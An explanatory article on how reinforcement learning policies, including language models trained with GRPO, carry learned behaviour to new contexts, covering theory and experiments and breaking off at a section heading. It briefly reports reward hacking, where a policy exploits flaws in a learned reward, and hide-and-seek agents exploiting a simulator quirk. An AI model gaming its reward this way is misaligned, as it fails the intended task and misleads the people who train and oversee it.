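# How reinforcement learning policies generalise learned behaviour across many contexts

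## What a policy is and what it means for it to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and its developers then use it in situations that training did not include, such as new game levels, real rooms instead of simulated ones, or unforeseen requests from users. A policy generalises to the extent that what it learned in training still works in these new situations.

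### One agent in one maze

Suppose an agent has to find the exit of a five-by-five maze. The state describes where the agent and the walls are. At each step the agent picks one of four actions: up, down, left or right. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An episode starts at the entrance and ends when the agent reaches the exit or has taken 20 steps. The full sequence of states and actions in an episode is called a rollout. The states, actions, rewards and rules of movement together form a Markov decision process (MDP).

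The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount for delay. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses the standard formulation, in which a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1 and t starting at 0. With γ = 0.9, an exit on the fifth move is worth about 0.66 and an exit on the tenth about 0.39. An agent that maximises its return will therefore favour short routes, even though no rule requires speed.

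Before training, the network's parameters are random and the agent chooses each direction about a quarter of the time. Learning consists of changing those probabilities.

### How a policy learns from its own attempts

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return J(θ). This looks as if it should require knowing how the maze works. It does not, for a reason that Lambert derives. The probability of a rollout is a product: the chance of the starting state, times the chance of each action under the policy, times the chance of each next state given that action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ. The rest disappear on differentiation, which leaves

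∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action taken in that state, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than usual.

In practice, the learner runs the current policy several times, scores each rollout, and subtracts the average score from each. It then makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. Next, it collects new rollouts from the updated policy, which makes the procedure on-policy. Subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of the update, but it removes much of the noise.

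Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which developers now use widely for language models, applies this idea with very little machinery. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained a second network just to predict the usual score. GRPO instead makes a group of G attempts from the same starting point and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

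Suppose the maze has a single junction where left leads to the exit and right to a dead end, and the policy picks each with probability 0.5. Four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes "left" more likely because of the first and last rollouts, and "right" less likely because of the middle two. If a single parameter sets the probability of going left through the logistic function, the average gradient is 0.5, and one step of size 1 raises that probability from 50% to about 62%.

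*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and k successes among G attempts, the update is the contrast between successful and failed attempts multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the attempts are all right or all wrong. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44% for groups of eight. A problem that the policy solves 5% of the time produces such a group about two times in three. GRPO thus learns from situations in which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and it does not reinforce a strategy that appears in no rollout.

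Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. As Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it for that reason. Dropping it also weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one attempt in many succeeds. If the contrast between successful and failed attempts is held equal, a group of four attempts with one success moves the policy 87% as far as one with two successes under GRPO, and 75% as far without the division. The choice of whether to divide therefore partly determines which situations shape the policy most.

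Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. With clipping, once an action's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, shifting it further gains nothing on that batch. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty subtracts β times the divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. If the reference splits 50–50 at the junction and the current policy goes left 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit.

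Later work has weakened or removed this penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sets β to 0.001 and replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the policy can move far from its starting point in stages. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Even when the penalty is used, it is computed on rollouts from training situations, so it does not directly limit how behaviour changes elsewhere.

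### Many mazes, and the generalisation gap

An agent trained in one maze can succeed by memorising "left, up, up, left" and ignoring the walls. The experimenter has to vary the maze to find out whether the agent has learned anything more general.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formalises decision-making across contexts. A contextual MDP has a set of contexts C, a set of states and a set of actions shared by all contexts, and a function that assigns each context c an MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The context stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. The motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device. The site may have no data on these, so it has to infer them from the pages a visitor opens while already choosing what to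 show, which makes some loss at the start of every visit unavoidable.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition as the basis for a general account of testing. The experimenter chooses a training set and a test set of contexts, trains the policy on the training set, and measures its average return on the test set. The test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training in the test contexts. A policy with memory may still adjust within an episode, for instance after two moves on an unexpectedly slippery floor. The survey's running example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program from a random seed. Agents train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and are then tested on the full range of levels.

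The usual summary of such a test is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = average return on training contexts − average return on test contexts

Suppose one maze policy reaches the exit in 95% of training mazes and 60% of new ones, and a second reaches it in 65% and 55%. Without discounting, their generalisation gaps are 0.35 and 0.10. The second policy has the smaller gap but does worse in new mazes. A policy that moves at random would have a gap near zero and be useless. The gap is also misleading when the test mazes are easier or harder than the training mazes. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement when a developer cares most that performance in use does not fall far below performance in training.

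Test mazes may come from the same generator as the training mazes, or they may be out-of-distribution, drawn from a different range. A large maze with a slippery floor is an intermediate case if the training set contains only small slippery mazes and large dry ones, because it combines familiar features in a new way. A maze twice the size of any in training is outside the familiar range. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others.

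No method can guarantee that a policy will succeed in every new context. If a green door marks the exit in every training maze and a trap in every test maze, the policy cannot learn the difference from training. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat generalisation as a class of problems, each needing its own assumption about what training and test contexts have in common, and they warn that improving generalisation in one setting can worsen it in another.

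### What can change between training and use

A new context can change what the agent observes. The walls may be blue instead of grey, or the camera may hang at a different angle, while the maze works as before. The right behaviour is unchanged, but the policy has to produce it from different observations. The survey classifies changes to the starting state separately, such as a new arrangement of walls, agent and exit. These also present the agent with unfamiliar scenes while the rules stay the same.

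An action may also have a different effect than it did in training, even though the maze can look identical until the agent moves. On a wet floor, a move to the left might carry the agent two squares, so a route that was best in training now overshoots the exit.

When what earns reward changes, the old behaviour may be skilful and still wrong. If an agent trained to reach an exit should now fetch a key and ignore the exit, no single policy can serve both goals unless its input indicates which one applies. Designers of tests in which the goal changes therefore usually give the agent a description of the goal.

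Finally, the available actions can change. A maze network with four outputs has no output for a jump. The formal framework of Kirk and colleagues assumes a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't cover this case.

Researchers have not studied these changes evenly. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 what the agent observes, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and many vary several at once. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Building a simulator with adjustable physics, or a fair way to tell an agent about a new goal, takes more work than programming new scenery. So simulated worlds provide more evidence about how policies generalise to new appearances and layouts than to new dynamics or goals.

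### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. This makes it a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. A rollout is a prompt with a complete answer. The context includes the user, the task and the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation.

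Lambert describes how the usual training setup differs from the maze. The policy starts as a network already trained on a large body of text, so it is competent before it receives any reward. Its answer to one prompt does not determine the next prompt. The reward normally comes once, for the finished answer, and is not discounted. GRPO then gives every token in that answer the same advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the good ones.

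All four kinds of change also occur with language models. A user may phrase a familiar question oddly, a software command may return something new, or the user may want a short answer where training rewarded long ones. A new tool adds an action, but the language model can handle this more easily than the maze agent because it can read a description of the tool in its prompt and call it by writing text, so the network needs no new outputs.

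Developers train these policies in three main ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of each token in a given example answer. This resembles a policy-gradient update in which every example has an advantage of +1. Unlike reinforcement learning, which uses the policy's own attempts, SFT uses answers from a person or another model, and no example lowers the probability of a bad answer.

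Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from comparisons. People see two answers and choose one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(answer i preferred to answer j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The policy is then trained to raise this score. Since the score only approximates what people want, training can end in reward hacking, where the policy exploits a flaw in the score instead of doing the intended task. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its R1 model, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The preferences do not always come from people. An earlier DeepSeek model judged the 66,000 comparisons used for R1's helpfulness score.

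Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can carry out, such as comparing a final number with the known answer or testing code. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero this way without prior SFT, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its work. But it performed modestly at writing and general question answering, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

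In its earlier experiment, *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, and scores on those benchmarks rose from 82.9% to 88.2% and from 46.8% to 51.7%. Scores also rose on two Chinese mathematics benchmarks outside the reinforcement learning data, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. This is transfer, because training in one context changed behaviour in another. The contexts were fairly similar, though, since both involved mathematics and the preceding SFT stage had included Chinese problems.

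These results raise three questions. The first is where strategies come from. R1-Zero's habit of checking its work may have been new, or the pretrained network may already have done it occasionally and reward only made it frequent. The second is what makes a strategy carry over, since reward for solving problems in English helps with problems in Chinese but leaves a model mediocre at writing. The third is how a habit comes to be repeated across users and settings. The policy uses the same parameters in every context, so an update from one maze or one user's prompt can change its behaviour in all the others, depending on which situations the network treats as the same.

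## What theory says about carrying behaviour to new contexts

For very simple policies, a few lines of algebra show how much an update in one context changes behaviour in another. Other results concern whether the behaviour that carries over is right for the new context, how similar contexts must be for training to cover them all, and what a policy must have learned if it succeeds at many goals.

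### Why an update in one context changes others

Suppose a chatbot either opens its answer with a compliment or does not. A list of numbers x, called features, describes each context: whether the user is a student, whether the question concerns code, whether the tone is casual, and so on. The policy has one weight per feature, and the weights θ set the log-odds of the habit:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ·x

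Here p is the probability of a compliment, and θ·x is the sum of each feature times its weight.

For this policy, the ∇ log π in the policy-gradient update equals (1 − p)x when the compliment appears and −px when it does not, and both are multiples of x. Every update from context A therefore adds some multiple of x_A to the weights, whatever the rewards or the step size. After any number of updates the total change is C·x_A for some number C. The log-odds rise by C(x_A·x_A) in A and by C(x_A·x_B) in another context B, so

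change in B / change in A = (x_A·x_B) / (x_A·x_A)

Suppose A has four features with the value 1 and B shares two of them, so the ratio is 2/4, or one half. The habit starts at 2% in A and 0.2% in B. Reward in A raises the habit there to 9.3%, a rise of 1.61 in the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 5. In B the log-odds rise by half as much, which multiplies the odds by √5, or about 2.2, and raises the habit to about 0.45%. Training never rewarded the habit in B and may not have included B at all.

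If A and B had no features in common, the habit's rate in B would have stayed at 0.2%. With a ratio of 0.9, it would have reached 0.85%. If the product x_A·x_B is negative, the habit becomes rarer in B, which is called negative transfer.

A small rise in the rate of compliments in B, from 0.2% to 0.45%, can matter because on-policy learning can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a rollout. If developers later train on B in groups of eight attempts, 3.5% of groups contain at least one compliment, instead of 1.6%. A reward in B that happens to favour compliments then has about twice as many chances to reinforce them. Such transfer is one candidate explanation for the spread of creature words in ChatGPT. A developer who wants the habit only in A can penalise it in B, which pushes the policy to rely on the features that differ between the two contexts. But the penalty also needs rollouts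 that contain the habit, and at these rates more than 96% of groups contain none.

Deep networks have no fixed list of features, but a similar formula holds for one small training step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which concerns language models that refuse harmless requests, takes it from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of output y for an input x′ when the model trains on a different input x. The learning rate is η, and G gives the direction and strength of training's push on the outputs at x. A converts changes in the network's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares the parameter changes that would most affect the outputs on the two inputs, so it measures how similarly the network treats them. For the compliment policy,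 K is x_A·x_B.

The linear model assumes that features stay fixed, but a deep network can learn new ones, which changes K. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that K stays nearly constant in very wide networks with suitable starting parameters and small learning rates. The evidence that this holds for language models is mixed but fairly encouraging. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as if K were fixed when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that K changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial K above 0.99. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features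 the model already has.

This stability is not automatic. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains it by adding a term that keeps the model near its pretrained state. A KL penalty is a similar restraint, so the linear approximation may be less reliable in reinforcement learning without one. Most of the supporting evidence also comes from training on given examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the data change with the policy. Long answers are also harder to analyse because each token alters the input for the next. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* avoids this problem by analysing only the first token, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis based on the same formula, calls the extension to language models "not straightforward". The ratio is therefore a better guide to the contexts in which behaviour will change together than to how much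 it will change.

### Why the best policy in training may not be the best in use

A policy may carry over exactly what it learned and still do badly in a new context. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. With enough practice the robot reads every training map perfectly, so using the map earns more reward in training. In a new zoo, peeking is the better choice if the robot misreads more than 5% of unfamiliar maps. Each map contains all the information the robot needs, but the training maps don't fully determine how to read new ones.

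Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the worlds the agent might face. The training contexts D rule out some worlds and make others more likely, which gives a posterior P(M | D). Each episode of what they call the epistemic POMDP draws one world M from this posterior and does not reveal which one. If the prior is correct, then

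expected test return of π = average return of π over worlds drawn from P(M | D)

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Given the training evidence, the real world is distributed according to the posterior, and the epistemic POMDP averages over the same posterior. The best policy for new contexts is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, and policies generally do better in a POMDP if they remember what has already happened.

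A case with two doors makes the difference concrete. The agent has two tries to open the correct door, and a sign shows which one it is. In training the agent has learned to read every sign and always succeeds on the first try. It now meets an unfamiliar sign and gives the left door a 60% chance of being correct. A policy that always picks the likelier door opens the left one twice and succeeds 60% of the time. A policy without memory can instead choose at random, opening the left door with probability q on each try:

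success = 0.6[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4[1 − q²] = 0.4 + 1.2q − q²

The agent's success rate is highest at q = 0.6, where it reaches 76%. A policy that remembers its first try opens the other door next and always succeeds. If all three policies read familiar signs perfectly, they earn the same reward in training, so that reward gives no reason to prefer the one with memory.

Ghosh and colleagues observed this failure in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item in each picture, lost a point for every wrong guess, and could keep guessing for up to 20 steps. They trained it on 10,000 images with DQN, a method that learns the value of each action. On unfamiliar images, the policy repeated its first wrong answer until it ran out of steps. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other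 tried answers from most to least likely.

When guesses are unlimited, the best memoryless policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that answer. For beliefs of 60% and 40%, it chooses the two answers about 55% and 45% of the time and makes an average of 0.98 wrong guesses, compared with 0.4 for process of elimination.

A policy can also be optimal in almost every world and still be a poor choice. Suppose an action called "switch" earns 1 point per step in 99% of worlds but loses 199 in the rest, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, yet it loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing between the two at random loses only half a point. Another of the paper's constructions has two equally likely worlds and two risky actions. One risky action earns 1 point in the first world and loses 2 in the second,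 the other does the reverse, and staying put earns 0. The best memoryless policy always stays put, although this is not the best action in either world.

The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem. A good maze policy might act predictably in familiar mazes and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones. Ghosh and colleagues approximated this with LEEP, a method that trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels. It penalises each policy for straying too far from a combined policy, in which an action stays likely if it is likely under any of the four. They compared LEEP with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on four Procgen games with the usual 200 training levels. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the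 maze game, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP avoided this decline.

The theory does not show that an ordinary deep network represents its uncertainty in this way. Such a network has no explicit posterior, and nobody knows the correct prior over the situations a deployed system will meet. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies trained on overlapping levels are a crude substitute for a posterior. Still, their result explains why agents with memory can have an advantage even when each observation seems to contain everything they need.

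### Reusing old policies when the reward changes

The goal may also change while the world stays the same. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case by separating what a policy brings about from how much those outcomes are worth. They assume that the reward at each step is φ·w, where φ counts relevant events, such as picking up a key or reaching an exit, and w gives the value of each event in the current task. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these events:

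ψ^π(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The return is then ψ^π(s, a)·w. If the reward changes, the agent only has to replace w to obtain the value of every old policy in the new task. It then applies generalised policy improvement, choosing the action

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w_new

At each step, the agent considers every action followed by every old policy and takes the first action of the best combination.

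Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with an exit two moves to the left and a key three moves to the right. It has already learned one policy for reaching exits and another for fetching keys. Reaching the exit ends the episode, and the agent can take the key only once. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| First move | Policy afterwards | Exit total | Key total | Value if exit = 0.5, key = 1 | Value if exit = 1, key = 0.6 |
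|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Exit | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Right | Exit | 0.73 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Left | Key | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Right | Key | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

When the key is worth more, the agent goes right. Once it has the key, the exit policy has the higher value, so the agent turns round and leaves. It earns about 1.05 in total, more than either old policy would earn alone. When the exit is worth 1 and the key 0.6, the agent leaves at once and earns 0.90, although fetching the key first would have earned 0.96. The method misses this plan because it compares only plans that follow one old policy to the end.

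Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact values the new policy is never worse than any of the old ones. The argument extends a classic result about improving a single policy. Taking the best first step and then following the best old policy is at least as good as following any old policy throughout, and making the same choice again at the next step can only help. They also bound how far the new policy falls short of the optimum:

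loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w_new to the nearest old w + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size of φ, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. Two tasks with similar weights give similar rewards at every step, so a policy that is good for one cannot be very bad for the other. The guarantee weakens over longer horizons because the factor 2/(1 − γ) grows from 20 when γ is 0.9 to 200 when γ is 0.99. Even small errors in a network's estimates can then make the bound useless.

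The method worked well in two simulated tests. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects whose values changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of learning without transfer. In the second, a robotic arm learned to reach four targets and also improved at reaching eight others it had not practised. The method had considerable help in this test, because φ contained the distances to all 12 targets.

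The approach therefore needs features that capture what future tasks will reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to some rewards that the features cannot express exactly. But the theory assumes that the physics stays the same, and it describes an agent that stores its old policies separately and can look up their values. It does not show that a single network trained in the usual way will organise what it has learned like this.

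### How similar the contexts must be

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, ask when a learner can find one policy for many worlds without an impossible amount of trial and error. This is easy if the worlds are almost identical, because training in one of them is then enough. If the rewards for any action differ by at most ξ_r between worlds, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ξ_tr, then a policy's total reward over an episode of H moves differs by at most (ξ_r + ξ_tr)H. With 100 moves and both ξ_r and ξ_tr equal to 0.0001, the total differs by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

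Differences of around 1/H between worlds, where H is the number of steps in an episode, are much harder to handle. Malik and colleagues study worlds that have similar rewards and dynamics and share a policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state, a condition they call Weak Proximity. They prove that finding such a policy can still take a number of trials that grows exponentially with H, even if each world is easy to solve separately.

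The proof uses a branching tree of paths. One path earns the full reward in every world, but each world also has many other paths that earn just as much there and almost nothing on average elsewhere. A learner can quickly find a good path in any one world, but it will almost certainly be one of these other paths. Halfway down a tree of H moves there are 2^(H/2 − 1) branches, and all but one look alike. With 100 moves, that is about 560 trillion.

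The problem becomes manageable under a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, which requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not only the start. The learner can then choose one action at a time. It samples many worlds, estimates the best return still available after each action, and picks the action with the highest average. This method fails in the tree because both branches at the start lead to a full reward in every world, though by different paths. Under Strong Proximity, one policy can achieve nearly all of these best returns at once, so the average is a reliable way to choose actions.

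The number of trials now grows only polynomially, but it can still be large. With 20 moves, four actions, an allowed error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 320,000 sampled worlds at each move, compared with Procgen's 200 training levels. The guarantee also requires that all worlds have the same states and predictable transitions, and that the learner can estimate the best achievable return from any state. Malik and colleagues describe it as "several steps removed from the practice of RL".

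The negative result describes the worst case. Real games and conversations are not built to hide the shared solution among decoys, and a deep network may benefit from regularities that the tree lacks. But the result shows that a learner cannot always find one policy for a group of worlds efficiently, even when the worlds look similar, each is easy to solve and a common solution exists. Learning a representation that treats similar situations alike does not avoid this limit, because if having the representation would make the problem easy, then finding it must be hard in the worst case.

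### What success at many goals requires

A policy that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for an agent that receives a goal as part of its input, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". They assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, with fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n steps in sequence. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

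|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices similar to bets. Suppose a move to the left sometimes ends in a slip. The agent has to make this move 100 times and can succeed either by slipping at most r times or by slipping more than r times. A competent agent pursues whichever outcome is more likely. As r increases from 0 to 100, its choice switches when r is near the typical number of slips. If the switch comes at about 30, the probability of slipping is about 30%. An observer can thus recover the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

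If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.10 for goals with 50 steps and 0.03 for goals with 500. For 500-step goals, even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one gives an error of at most 0.04. The bound is less informative for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound for the 500-step agent with 90% relative success is about 0.002, twice the event's probability, so such an agent may know very little about unusual accidents.

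The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal but whose choices give no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

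*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean only the probabilities of what each action will lead to. Their proof shows that the policy contains this information, but the network may not use it to plan. The proof also does not establish whether ordinary training will produce an agent with the required competence. It covers only fully observable environments, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

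The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in a familiar environment. An agent that knows exactly how often it slips on one floor may still perform badly on another. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that adapt when the environment itself changes. Those agents must also know which parts of the world cause changes in others, and transition probabilities do not always reveal this. Skill at many goals in one environment is therefore weaker evidence of how a policy will perform when the rules change.

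## Experiments on how agents find strategies that earn reward

Reward can only strengthen a strategy that appears in a rollout. Experiments on discovery therefore test what leads an agent to try something useful for the first time. For language models, they also test whether reward training teaches the model anything it could not already do.

### Exploration and credit

An untrained agent explores by acting at random. Suppose the only route out of a maze is ten moves long, with four directions to choose from at each move. Random play finds the exit about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), and every other attempt earns 0. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A designer can add small rewards along the route only if they already know it. Count-based exploration does not require that knowledge, because it gives the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited.

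Once an attempt succeeds, the learner has to work out which moves to credit. A basic policy-gradient update reinforces all of them, including any detours. Over many rollouts, useless moves appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their updates roughly cancel, but this takes more rollouts as episodes get longer. A second network that predicts future reward can speed up learning. If its prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a move, that move gets credit of about 0.2, even if the reward arrives much later.

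### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also lead agents to discover strategies. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they were not rewarded for doing so. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

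Six stages of strategy appeared:

| Approximate episodes so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
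| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Each strategy made the next one useful. Seekers had little use for ramps until hiders built shelters, and hiders had no reason to lock ramps until seekers climbed them. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but agents then learned box surfing, which relied on a quirk of the simulator that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

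The hide-and-seek agents never reached ramp defence when trained with much smaller batches, and fewer stages appeared when their surroundings were less randomised. The team also trained agents with count-based exploration, which gives a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. These agents moved boxes often when the bonus depended only on where the boxes were. They moved boxes far less when it depended on everything an agent could observe, because they could reach so many new states without touching a box. Unlike hide-and-seek, count-based exploration thus needed a person to pick out the interesting features.

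The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek carried over only modestly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five tests and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had first been trained with count-based exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests. But although they had practised building shelters, they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused their way of perceiving objects but could not easily separate one skill from the rest of the game.

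### New strategies or more frequent old ones

A language model that picked tokens at random would almost never find an answer that earns reward, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token answers. Pretraining solves this by making sensible text likely from the start, but it may also limit what the model tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that answers far from the model's usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps the policy close to what it already does.

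They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%, since 256 attempts nearly always solve A and solve B 92% of the time. If training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers it on B to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

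Yue and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a loss of about 43 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the new ones.

The same crossover appeared in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the results, because the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. Supervised training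 on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k tested.

One possible cause is that the policy's answers become less varied as it trains. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as random as the base model's, but this narrowed the gap only slightly.

These results are good evidence that this kind of training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but weaker evidence that it can never create new ones. The pass@k metric cannot distinguish a strategy that the base model never uses from one it uses once in 10,000 attempts, and it counts solved problems, not methods. The closer comparison of the solutions themselves covered only two problems. Going from one success in 256 attempts to one in four is also a large change in behaviour for a user who asks once, whether or not the strategy is new.

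### Longer training

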